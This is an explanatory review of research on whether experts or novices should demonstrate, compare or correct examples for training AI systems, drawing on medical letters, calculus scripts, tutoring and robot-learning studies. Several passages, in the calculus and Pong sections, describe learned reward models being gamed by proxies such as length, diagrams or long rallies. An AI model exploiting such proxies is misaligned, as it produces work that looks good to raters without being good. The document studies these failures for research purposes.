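# How annotator expertise changes whether to ask people to demonstrate, compare or correct

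## The three requests and what counts as expertise

Many machine-learning systems learn what good work looks like from people, because nobody can write the standard down as a formula. The designers of such a system recruit people, called annotators, and decide whether to ask them for demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. In a demonstration, the annotator performs the task from scratch, and the system learns from the result. In a comparison, the annotator sees two attempts at the same task and says which is better. In a correction, the annotator improves an existing attempt by a machine or another person. Which request works best depends in part on how much the annotator knows about the task.

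### A letter written, chosen or repaired

When a patient goes home from hospital, for example, a hospital doctor sends her family doctor a discharge letter. Suppose she came in with pneumonia, and the ward doctors stopped one of her blood-pressure tablets because her pressure had fallen too low. The family doctor needs to know that she no longer takes the tablet and when to check her pressure again.

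For a demonstration, the annotator gets the case notes and writes the whole letter. A language model is then trained to make the words of that letter more probable given those notes, including words that reflect the writer's bad habits.

For a comparison, the annotator gets two drafts, one of which lists the tablet as if the patient were still taking it, and picks the better one. As Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the answer carries at most one bit, the information in a reply to a yes-or-no question. It doesn't explain why the annotator chose that draft. Designers therefore collect many such answers and use them to train a reward model, a model that scores how good an output is. In practice, an answer can carry much less than a bit. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast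 to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. In theory, the most efficient question is whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but no passenger can answer it.

For a correction, the annotator gets only the faulty draft, strikes the tablet off the list and adds a line about the blood-pressure check. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, extract three signals from such an edit: the edited letter as an example to imitate, a comparison in which it beats the original, and the amount of editing as a rough measure of how bad the draft was. The edit also shows where the fault was. Misra and colleagues warn that a person may only partly improve a draft. A model that imitates the edit would then learn to write a mediocre letter, but the comparison between the two versions would still hold. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching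 for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, takes the more cautious view and treats a correction as a "localized comparison" with the original attempt.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all of this into one formula. They treat every answer as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that a person picks an option with a probability proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the option's quality and β measures how reliably the person finds quality. With two drafts A and B the formula becomes:

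P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 0, the person chooses at random. If A is better by one unit, a person with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time and a person with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

The three requests differ in the set of options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the options are the two drafts on the screen. In a demonstration, they are every letter the person could have written, so a demonstration carries much more information because the person has chosen one letter over all the others. In a correction, they are every change the person could have made to that particular attempt. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns about the rug but not the goal. A demonstration also gives information about the goal, since the person could have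 walked somewhere else. A correction to the middle of a path gives no information about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

Jeon and colleagues note that an unseen set of options is risky because the designers may get it wrong. The risk is serious when annotators differ in skill. A medical student who leaves out the blood-pressure check may not know that the letter needs one. Under the formula, the complete letter was among his options and he turned it down, so the system infers that the check is unwanted. Changing β does not really fix this, because he was never able to write the better letter. Even skilled people may not demonstrate what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite driving research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they had in their own demonstrations.

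### The argument for asking novices to compare

An expert, in the strict sense, is a person with tested skill in the particular task. A novice is a person without it, who may be highly educated in something else: a professor of law is a novice at discharge letters. The usual case for giving comparisons to novices has these premises:

- Producing a good answer takes more skill than recognising one.
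- A novice's mistakes in comparing are mostly random, so they shrink when many novices answer.
- Experts are too scarce to produce everything that a system has to learn from.

If all of this is true, designers should ask novices to compare and spend their few expert hours on work that novices cannot do.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give a well-known statement of the premise about producing and recognising in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan from the AI laboratory DeepMind. They explicitly assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", but leave open whether "easier" refers to labour, effort or the number of insights required. They also say that yes-or-no questions are an exception. For example, anyone who can tell whether "yes" is the right answer to "Should the patient restart her tablet next week?"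 could have answered the question themselves. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again when the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one.

Even if all this is true, the argument for novices also requires the expert's lead over the novice to be smaller in comparing than in writing. Comparing could be easier for everybody and still leave that lead unchanged. To test this, researchers would have to give the same experts and novices the same cases, ask each person to both write and compare, and score everything against an independent standard. Accuracy on comparisons alone would not show whether the lead had shrunk. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), an article in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*, presents a theory that puts evaluation at the core of proficiency. In this theory, a person doing any task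 must notice the relevant features and then decide what to do. If that is right, somebody who cannot write the letter may well lack what a good judge of letters needs, and the expert's lead should not shrink much.

The other two premises call for different evidence. To test the claim about random mistakes, researchers need many novices to judge the same pairs, and a trustworthy answer key, so that they can see whether the pooled answer gets closer to the key as they add people. To test the claim about scarcity, they need data on wages, minutes per answer and the number of qualified people willing to do the work. Most studies support one premise and don't address the others.

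The argument does not cover correction. It belongs somewhere between the other two requests, because the annotator needs the skill to spot a fault and then the skill to repair it. The repair is usually less work than writing a whole letter, but spotting the fault can be harder than it is in a comparison. An annotator comparing two drafts can notice that only one mentions the stopped tablet, while an annotator correcting a single draft has no second draft to reveal the omission.

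A novice who misses the fault also gives a flawed draft the same score as a perfect one, because in the scheme of Misra and colleagues, a draft that the user leaves alone has an edit cost of zero. They argue that users will make good edits because they are solving their own problems and have a stake in the result, though their experiments use simulated users. A hired novice has no such stake and may not know that anything needs fixing.

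### Four meanings of "expert"

Most studies select their experts by credential (a degree or a certificate), years of work or specialisation. A few test them on the task, using questions whose answers the researchers already know. Someone who counts as an expert by one of these criteria may not by another.

Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, recorded all four for the same people. They asked 481 German health professionals whether each of 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration, which is skin softened by long contact with fluid. The credential was dermatology training or a nursing certificate in wound care. The last column of the table comes from a regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others constant.

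| Who counts as an expert | Experts' accuracy | Everyone else's accuracy | Contribution in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of the credential | 85.0% | 73.2% | 8.3 percentage points |
| People with more than five years of work | 80.4% | 73.1% | 0.1 points per year, not significant |
| People who had focused on wound care | 82.2% | 75.8% | 0.2 points, not significant |

A researcher who had recorded only whether clinicians focused on wound care would have reported that specialists beat the others by more than six points. Nearly all of that lead disappears in the regression, which also includes the credential and participants' confidence in their own diagnoses. Specialists were more likely to hold the credential and tended to be more confident. So the credential is the best of these three labels, but it is still a weak substitute for a test, since all seven characteristics in the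 regression together explained only about 24% of the variation in accuracy.

Sorting people by years of experience gives very different groups from sorting them by credential. Of the 481 participants, 413 had more than five years of experience but only 249 held the credential, so at least 164 were experts by years and novices by credential. Suppose one study reports a small gap between experts and novices in comparing, and another reports a large gap in writing. If the first sorted people by years and the second by credential, the two gaps aren't on a common scale, and the difference between them may have nothing to do with the tasks.

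Reputation among colleagues is no better a guide to accuracy than years of experience. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops with 123 professionals from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated how well each of their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own field, then answered the questions themselves. The ratings correlated with years of experience in every workshop (0.49 to 0.84) and less consistently with qualifications, but they did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. This evidence is limited because each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions, which could hide a moderate relation, and in most workshops the correlation was in the expected direction. But *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a later study of people who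 predicted whether scientific findings would replicate, also did not detect a link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. Numeracy scores did correlate moderately with accuracy in that study, which suggests that testing a relevant component skill can help predict accuracy even when credentials and experience don't.

Changing the criterion for expertise can change what kind of mistake experts seem to make. In *Don't overthink it*, a study of how people find errors in business process diagrams, experts who gave a wrong diagnosis were more inclined than novices to report false anomalies involving invalid symbols. When the researchers regrouped the experts by measured performance, the high performers were instead more likely than the underperforming experts to answer "no error" when there was one. They found errors no more often, but did better on error-free diagrams. Anyone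 hiring people to correct drafts would want to know which tendency to expect.

Measured performance is also limited because it describes how well a particular person does a particular task. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines expertise as the ability to assess an attempt reliably, and its measure of expertise, β, varies between teachers and, for the same teacher, between questions. A pharmacist might judge the medication list in a discharge letter better than anyone on the ward but judge the physiotherapy plan poorly.

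### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that do not

Suppose two panels of novices compare the same 100 pairs of discharge letters. The novices on one panel care about the task but get tired. Each picks the worse letter in about 30 pairs, and because they tire at different moments, they get different pairs wrong. Their mistakes are random error, and a majority vote among eleven of these novices picks the better letter in about 92 of the 100 pairs.

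The novices on the other panel never tire, but they all assume the longer letter is more thorough. In 70 pairs they happen to be right. In the other 30, the longer letter is padded and the shorter one is better. Each of these novices is also wrong in 30 pairs, but the error is shared. They are all wrong in the same 30, so a vote among eleven thousand of them would be too. Real groups presumably make mistakes of both kinds, and the argument for novices depends on the proportion.

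The formula of Jeon and colleagues cannot describe the second panel unless the designers allow that these people are pursuing a different r. With any β above zero, the better draft always has more than an even chance of being chosen, so enough answers will reveal it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated teachers also make this kind of random error. Simulations built on the formula can show how to handle random error efficiently, but they cannot show that novices' errors are random, because the researchers assumed that from the start.

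Shared error also harms what a system learns. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, show that machine learning tolerates considerable disagreement between annotators if it looks like random noise. When the disagreement has a pattern, the algorithm learns that pattern along with the real ones, and the performance figures come out better than they should. A reward model trained on the second panel would learn to treat length as a sign of quality. If the designers then tested it on new judgments from the same novices, it would match nearly all of them.

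Random error also does harm, and how much may depend on the type of request. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) added noise of comparable size to simulated comparisons and simulated demonstrations for walking robots. The noise reduced the correlation between learned and true rewards more for comparisons than for demonstrations, though demonstrations started from a lower correlation. The result suggests that comparisons may be less robust to noise, but it doesn't measure how novices perform, because the study used no human annotators and the noise followed a simple bell curve.

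### Why agreement is not correctness

Researchers often have no answer key, so they report the agreement rate instead, which is how often two annotators give the same answer to the same comparison. The two panels show that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Two tired novices agree on about 58% of pairs (both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9%), while two novices who prefer length agree on every pair. Individually, the novices in both panels are equally accurate, but voting can't remove the mistakes of the panel that always agrees.

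Computational linguists have nonetheless relied on agreement as a sign of quality. Reidsma and Carletta describe a widespread belief that data is fit for use if it scores 0.8 on a statistic such as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that agreement reveals little about the quality or attentiveness of the annotators, and proposes that researchers also check whether each annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again. This check is a good way to catch the tired novices, but it would miss the novices who prefer length, because they would apply that preference consistently.

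They would also pass the more elaborate test in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, which measures expertise without an answer key. A judge scores well by responding differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to similar ones (consistency). Even a rule as crude as "take the longer letter" does both. Larrick and Feiler make the same point in *Expertise in Decision Making* with the example of an astrologer, whose reasoning can be consistent and even eloquent without any link to performance.

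High agreement tends to accompany high accuracy when a group is mostly right, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. In the wound study, kappa was 0.53 among clinicians with the credential and 0.28 among those without, and the credentialed group was also more accurate. But the answer key was also based on agreement. One certified wound expert preselected photographs in which the presence or absence of maceration was clear, five more judged them independently, and Kücking and colleagues drew the 30 test images from those with a unanimous verdict. There is no routine laboratory test for wound maceration that could show the experts were wrong. If certified clinicians share a mistaken idea of what maceration looks like, the study would have counted that mistake as correct and marked down an uncertified nurse who judged the wound correctly.

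## Mathematics: comparing answers one could not write

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether novices can judge work they could not produce, because many clever people could not start a university question. For *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) recruited nine social-science postgraduates who had given up mathematics after school and had never studied calculus. They judged first-year mathematics students' answers to a question on multivariable calculus, the calculus of functions with more than one input.

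The question defined a function of x and y that equals 0 when x < 0. When x ≥ 0, it equals x² if y ≥ 0 and −x if y < 0. The students had 15 minutes to explain its limits, continuity and partial derivatives on one side of paper, using any mix of words, symbols and diagrams. A good answer points out that the function jumps along the positive x-axis. At x = 2, for example, its value is 4 on the axis and −2 just below it. A common wrong answer is that the function is continuous everywhere.

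Three groups then compared pairs of scripts without a marking scheme and chose the one that showed better conceptual understanding. The peers were 193 of the students. The experts were 11 mathematics lecturers and 9 mathematics postgraduates, whom Jones and Alcock selected by position without testing them as judges. The third group was the nine novices. The experts prepared by taking the test, but Jones and Alcock considered the novices "by definition incapable" of this and gave them three sample answers to rank instead.

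### From choices to a scale

Jones and Alcock turned the choices into scores with the Rasch model. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula for a choice between two drafts, with β set to 1 and each script's score in place of its quality r. If script A beats script B in three comparisons out of four, A's score should be 1.1 units above B's. If B beats C equally often, A's score should be 2.2 units above C's, and the model predicts that A would win 90% of its comparisons with C, even if nobody compared the two directly. A computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded choices most probable.

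More judgements give steadier scores, so a group that judged more would look better for that reason alone. The novices made 1,217 judgements, while the peers and the experts each made about 2,800. Jones and Alcock therefore randomly split the peers into two groups and the experts into two groups, then drew 1,217 judgements at random from each of the four. The analysis included 168 scripts, so each script appeared in about 14 of a group's comparisons.

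They predicted that the novices' scores would match the experts' poorly, because people who can't follow the mathematics can judge only how it looks. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the share of random pairs that would be in the same order in both sets of scores, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
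|---|---|---|
| One group of experts with the other | 0.86 | 83% |
| Peers with experts | 0.77 | 78% |
| One group of peers with the other | 0.72 | 76% |
| Novices with experts | 0.64 | 72% |

The novices did significantly worse than the peers, but much better than Jones and Alcock had expected. Although the novices could not have written any of the answer themselves, they ranked the scripts in an order that a mathematician would largely agree with.

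The experts' opinion is the only real standard here. Jones and Alcock also compared the scores with the students' marks on five other assessments from the same course, but those marks correlated only weakly with one another (0.35 on average). The experts' scores correlated with the marks at 0.31 and the peers' scores at 0.20. Jones and Alcock report no figure for the novices.

### What the novices were looking at

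After the study, a researcher showed pairs of scripts to seven experts, nine students and three novices and asked them to explain their choices. The experts mentioned both mathematics and presentation. One criticised a script whose writer included a contour plot but claimed the function was continuous at all points. A student preferred the layout of one script but thought the content of the other was more accurate. The novices talked only about presentation. One preferred a script for its order and its clearer diagrams, and admitted, "I don't really understand the maths of it".

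Jones and Alcock suspected that length had helped the novices, so they ranked the scanned scripts by file size, a crude measure of how much a student had written. File size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the novices' scores. This supports their suspicion, but length explains only part of the agreement. If it were the only thing connecting the two sets of scores, they would correlate at about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, but they correlate at 0.64. Most of the novices' success must have come from something that file size doesn't measure, such as diagrams, layout and the order of the argument.

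Such cues could produce agreement with experts in two ways. Students who understand more may also present their work better. They had the question six days in advance, along with a list of things to consider that included well-labelled diagrams and a helpful layout, so the students who prepared hardest may have improved both their mathematics and their presentation. Or the experts may have liked good presentation too, and rewarded it regardless of the mathematics. In that case, some of the 0.64 reflects a taste that experts and novices share. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody marked the mathematics independently of its presentation.

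Either way, the cues would mislead a judge comparing a tidy, well-illustrated script that calls the function continuous everywhere with a messy one that finds the jump. They would also fail if writers learned what the judges liked. A system trained on these novices' choices could improve its score by adding diagrams and length, and presentation would then no longer indicate understanding.

Adding more novices would hardly help. The Rasch analysis gives each group a separation reliability, which is close to 1 when the differences between the scripts' scores are large compared with the uncertainty in those scores. The novices had the highest, 0.97, against 0.93 and 0.89 for the experts and 0.73 and 0.86 for the peers. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined 101 datasets of this kind and concluded that separation reliability is a good proxy for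 agreement between judges. They recommend a threshold of 0.8. By that standard, the novices pass and one of the peer groups fails, even though the peers were closer to the experts than the novices were.

If 0.97 is about right, the novices' scores contain almost no random error for extra judges to remove. The standard correction for unreliable measurement, which divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, suggests that an unlimited number of similar novices would raise 0.64 to only about 0.65. The same correction, based on how well the two groups of peers agreed, raises the peers' 0.77 to about 0.84. So nearly all of the novices' disagreement with the experts seems to come from errors the novices shared, while the peers' scores still contained a good deal of random error. This estimate is rough because only nine novices took part, each making about 135 judgements. Another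 nine, from a department with different ideas about good presentation, might have agreed less with the first nine.

### Choosing between two good scripts

The scripts ranged from very poor to very good, and a correlation over such a range is weak evidence about close calls. A panel might always be able to tell a script in the top half from one in the bottom half, but have no idea which of two scripts in the same half is better. Half of all random pairs contain one script from each half, and the panel would get all of these right. It would guess on the rest and get half of them right, which makes 75% overall. Its scores would correlate with the true ones at about 0.80, which is higher than the novices managed, even though the panel cannot tell which of two good scripts is better.

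The real novices probably weren't that extreme. But even if their scores tracked the experts' equally well at every level of quality, the correlation between novices and experts would fall from 0.64 to about 0.38 among the best quarter of the scripts, because those scripts differ less. The correlation between the two expert groups would fall from 0.86 to about 0.64. The assumption overstates the novices' agreement with experts if, as seems likely, the best scripts resemble one another in length and neatness. This case matters for training language models, because two drafts from the same model are often equally fluent and tidy.

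Experts seem able to make such choices. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of the same proposition and agreed very strongly about which ones explained it best.

*Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?* (Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis, 2022) is the nearest test with less expert judges. Sixteen mathematicians and 32 undergraduates compared ten explanations, each written by a different mathematician. Each group made 320 comparisons, and the two groups largely agreed. This is encouraging because all the writers were competent, so the agreement could not have come from simply separating competent work from incompetent work. But mathematicians write explanations for people like these undergraduates. Part of an explanation's quality is whether it makes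 sense to a student, and a student is well placed to judge that. The result doesn't show that the same student, let alone a sociologist, could spot the subtler mistake in two polished calculus scripts.

### Judges who know some of the mathematics

Jones and Sirl (2017), in *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*, repeated the peer part of the experiment with another first-year calculus class and software that displayed the scripts more clearly. When they repeatedly split the 132 student judges into random halves, the two halves' scores typically correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.72 in the earlier study. Two experts also made 50 judgements each, and neither stood out as inconsistent with the students.

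In a survey, 71 of the students rated the accuracy of the answers as the strongest influence on their choices, at 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the quantity of ink at 1.6. People may not know what influences them, or may not admit it, but these answers differ from what the novices said in the earlier interviews. Partial knowledge can also mislead judges. One student reported judging most scripts against their own answer, since nobody had told them the right one. A student in Jones and Alcock's study noted that at least half the scripts they read called the function continuous everywhere, and that people who believed this would probably mark down a correct answer. The peers could share this error even though they knew far more calculus than the novices.

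School pupils can also make these comparisons. In *Peer assessment using comparative and absolute judgement*, Jones and Wheadon (2015) had 157 pupils aged 13 to 15 assess 24 answers that children at another school had written to a question about fractions. They randomly assigned some pupils to compare pairs and others to rate one answer at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. The pupils' comparisons correlated at 0.85 with those of eight mathematics educators. The pupils' ratings correlated at 0.07 with an expert's ratings, which is no better than chance. The change of method affected expert judgement much less, since the expert's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the educators' comparisons.

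The gap between pupils and experts was small for comparisons and very large for ratings, which fits the argument for novices. However, the alternative to comparing was scoring, and neither group wrote answers. The pupils also knew some of the mathematics. They had a strip of paper with the fractions in the correct order, they could talk to their neighbours, and the schools had left out their lowest-achieving classes. It is also strange that the ratings failed so completely, because a pupil who can pick the better of two answers ought to give it a slightly higher score. Jones and Wheadon suggest that another kind of scale might be worth trying.

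A milder result comes from reading comprehension. Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*, divided about 40 untrained crowdworkers between two tasks. Workers who saw one answer at a time judged 73% of them correctly, while those who saw a right and a wrong answer together picked the right one 86% of the time. Much of this improvement comes from having two answers to compare. Under the usual model of such decisions, a person who judges 73% of single answers correctly should be right on about 81% of pairs without understanding the passage any better.

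### Replying to a pupil's mistake

None of these studies measures the gap in writing. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) set up part of such a test by asking mathematicians and undergraduates to explain what mathematicians mean by proof, then having mathematicians compare the answers. A study of tutoring provides the ratings for a more everyday task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, took 700 conversations in which a child had just made a mistake in mathematics. They came from an online service where tutors taught American children in the first to fifth grades by text message. The tutors may well have known the mathematics, but they were novices at this task because they lacked a teacher's training in how to respond. Wang and colleagues asked experienced mathematics teachers to write their own replies. The four who worked out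 the method had each taught for at least six years.

In one conversation, a tutor asked for 15 − 6 and the child answered 11. The tutor replied, "That was a good effort." The teacher told the child that 11 was close, then counted down six numbers from 15 to 9. The teachers generally worked on how the child had reached the answer, while the tutors tended to praise the attempt, give the answer away or tell the child to try again.

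Other teachers, who did not know who wrote each reply, compared the two on a scale from −2 (the tutor's reply is much better) to 2 (the expert's reply is much better). On average, they favoured the experts' replies on all three measures, with scores of 1.26 for which reply they would rather send, 1.19 for usefulness and 0.86 for care.

The true gap is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues found the mistakes by searching for stock phrases in the tutors' messages, such as "good try" and "effort", so the sample favours moments when a tutor sent something formulaic. The tutor may have given real help in the next message, which the raters did not assess. The tutors also replied live, while the teachers could take their time. Since all the raters were teachers, the scores measure how well a reply meets teachers' standards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the children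 learned more.

The teachers' knowledge was useful in a shorter form than a whole reply. Before writing, each teacher chose the type of error, a strategy and its purpose from lists that the first teachers had helped to draw up. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 0.54 against the tutors on the preference question when it replied unaided, 0.95 when it received a teacher's three choices for that conversation, and 1.02 when it made its own choices from the same lists. At least for this model, having the lists seems to have helped as much as having a teacher choose from them for each conversation.

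After training, the teachers took 2 to 10 minutes per conversation, including the time spent on those choices. Wang and colleagues paid them $40 an hour, so each conversation cost between $1.33 and $6.67. Comparing isn't necessarily quicker. Jones and Alcock told their students to expect about three minutes per pair, and at that pace the novices' 1,217 judgements would take 61 hours. That is about 22 minutes per script ranked, longer than the 15 minutes the students had to write one.

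## Robots and games: unskilled operators as demonstrators and judges

Robotics can measure the gap in demonstration that the mathematics studies left open, because checking whether a robot has put a can in a bin doesn't require a panel of experts to agree. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared what robots learn from skilled and unskilled operators. Six people used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms that they watched on video. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In a harder task, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod.

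Mandlekar and colleagues trained the same algorithms on each pair's 100 demonstrations. The simplest, behavioural cloning, learns to copy the operator's action in each situation. A version with memory also uses the last few moments of movement. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded.

| Who gave the demonstrations | Can, simple cloning | Can, cloning with memory | Nut, simple cloning | Nut, cloning with memory |
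|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate pair | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced pair | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |

The experienced pair's lead over the inexperienced pair shrinks when the algorithm has a memory, from 27 points to 7 with the can but only from 37 to 27 with the nut. So even within one study, how much performance is lost by using novices as demonstrators depends on the algorithm and the task. Each group had only two people, so some of the differences may come from individual habits.

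Simple cloning performs poorly because it chooses the action with the smallest squared distance from what the operators did. If one operator swings the arm round the left side of the rod and another goes round the right, averaging their actions sends the arm straight into the rod. The version with a memory can learn that there are several likely actions and use the recent movement to identify which route the arm has already started. When Mandlekar and colleagues forced this version to predict a single action, its success rate fell significantly on the data from several operators.

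The inexperienced pair's demonstrations were also slow. They took an average of 304 time steps to move the can, compared with 143 for the experienced pair, and 357 compared with 185 for the nut. Mandlekar and colleagues mention jerky movement, missed grasps and differences in strategy as typical faults when operators vary in skill. In the time the novices needed for 100 demonstrations with the nut, the experienced pair could have given about 190 better ones.

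### Keeping or discarding weak demonstrations

A designer who already has expert demonstrations may benefit from adding novices' demonstrations, depending on the learning method. When Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations of the nut task from the inexperienced pair to 100 from the experienced pair, the success rate of simple cloning fell from 59% to 47%, while that of cloning with memory rose from 66% to 73%. But cloning with memory reached 84% with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and only 78% with 300 from all six people.

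Researchers have since tried to pick out the weak demonstrations automatically, with mixed results. *CuraEval* (2026) tested this on the mixed-skill data from the 2021 study and found no selection that did significantly better than keeping everything. One apparent benefit reversed when the evaluation procedure changed. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) suggests that selection can fail because scores based only on the operator's actions miss the structural faults that harm the robot's learning. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that even a small share of poor demonstrations can do disproportionate damage when designers use them to fine-tune a robot that already works. This is consistent with *CuraEval*, because fine-tuning on poor demonstrations can degrade performance the robot already has.

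Some of what looks like a lack of skill comes from the equipment. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a multi-fingered robot hand through a screen. Those who saw a simplified hand with the thumb and index finger emphasised succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, while those who saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 320. This higher success rate did not always make their demonstrations better for training. Among three groups of novices, the group that saw the simplified hand produced the worst robot (46% success) when the robot observed the hand in full detail, and the best (57%) when it observed a simplified hand too.

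Novices can also learn to teach. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), most people who taught a robot without guidance made the same mistake of repeatedly changing the direction of their inputs but never the strength. Guidance improved teaching quality by 79% on the skills people practised and by 64% on other skills.

It may be cheaper to have unskilled people judge demonstrations than give them. In another experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues, an experienced operator gave two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the bin and the other tossing it away. After training on all 200, cloning with memory succeeded only 70% of the time. The best of the six algorithms reached 75%, even though it had information about which attempts succeeded. Yet 100 good demonstrations from a similar set were enough for nearly perfect performance.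 Someone who had never steered a robot arm could have removed the bad half by checking whether the can landed in the bin.

### Teaching a backflip by choosing between clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip without any demonstrations. A person can easily recognise a backflip but would struggle to demonstrate one with this robot, because that means controlling the joints of a body quite unlike a human one.

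The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the one that looks more like the beginning of a backflip. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It uses Jeon and colleagues' formula, and scores a clip by adding up the scores of its moments. The robot then practises whatever the reward model scores highly, which produces new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

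This strongly supports the premise that producing a behaviour can take more skill than recognising it. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the judges were Christiano and colleagues, who had designed the algorithm. They also didn't compare judges of different skill, so the experiment can't show whether experts outperform novices by less when comparing than when demonstrating.

Christiano and colleagues also ran a better test of ordinary judges. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm or the simulated robots compared clips to teach six standard robot tasks and seven Atari video games. They made 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per game, typically taking three to five seconds for each. Every task and game has a true score, which the learner never saw. The researchers could therefore replace the contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher score,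 and measure how much the contractors' mistakes hurt learning.

On the robot tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. On most of the games, training on people's answers worked about as well as training on the program's or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers were often about as useful as 3,300 from the program. The clearest failure was Q*bert, where the system trained by people never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing. They also point to human error and disagreement between contractors, as well as the irregular timing of the answers, which has nothing to do with skill. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences may be luck.

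In two cases, training on the contractors' judgments worked better than training on the true score. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises only when the car passes another one, which an untrained system rarely does by accident. The contractors gave credit for getting closer to other cars, so the system had feedback to learn from. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the contractors followed an instruction to prefer clips where it was standing upright, which turned out to be useful.

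The researchers supplied that instruction, along with much of the other knowledge behind the contractors' choices. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, they told the contractors to choose the robot that had moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. For the games, the contractors received a list of good and bad events and had to play for five minutes before judging. A person with such a list mostly needs to watch carefully. Christiano and colleagues still assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Under this assumption, the chance that the judge picks the better clip can't exceed 95%, whereas in the original formula it approaches 100%.

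### Learning from ranked failures

Christiano and colleagues needed people to keep answering while the robot learned. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for much less: a ranking of a few bad demonstrations, made once. Their method, T-REX, works as follows:

1. Collect about a dozen attempts, which can all be poor, and rank them from worst to best.
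2. Pick two attempts at random, cut a short stretch from each, and label the stretch from the higher-ranked attempt as the better one. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a good attempt has bad moments.
3. Train a reward model on thousands of such pairs, so that stretches from better attempts tend to get a higher total.
4. Let a new learner practise until it earns as much of this reward as it can. It doesn't imitate the demonstrations at all.

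Suppose a robot's three attempts at running cover one, two and three metres before it falls. A learner that copies them will probably run about three metres at best. A reward model trained to fit the ranking of the attempts may instead reward all forward movement, so a learner that found a way to run ten metres would score higher than any of the demonstrations. In one actual experiment with a simulated running robot, the best demonstration covered 12.5 units of distance, while T-REX covered 46.9 and a standard imitation method covered 7.7.

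The method assumes that whatever separates a bad attempt from a mediocre one also separates a mediocre one from a good one, which isn't always true. In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher scores to long, close games, presumably because the better of the poor players had survived longer. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem when they collected all their comparisons at the start. Their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Long games are a sign of skill among poor players, much as a full page was a sign of understanding in the calculus study, but they stop being one once a player is good enough to win. People who compare new clips during training have a chance to notice this.

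Most of the demonstrations came from partly trained programs, but Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices playing five games, which they ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of the games, including Q*bert, where it scored 6,869 against the novice's 875. It failed in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600. Both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several goals. A dozen poor attempts at such a game may not contain what a learner needs to know, even when they are ranked well.

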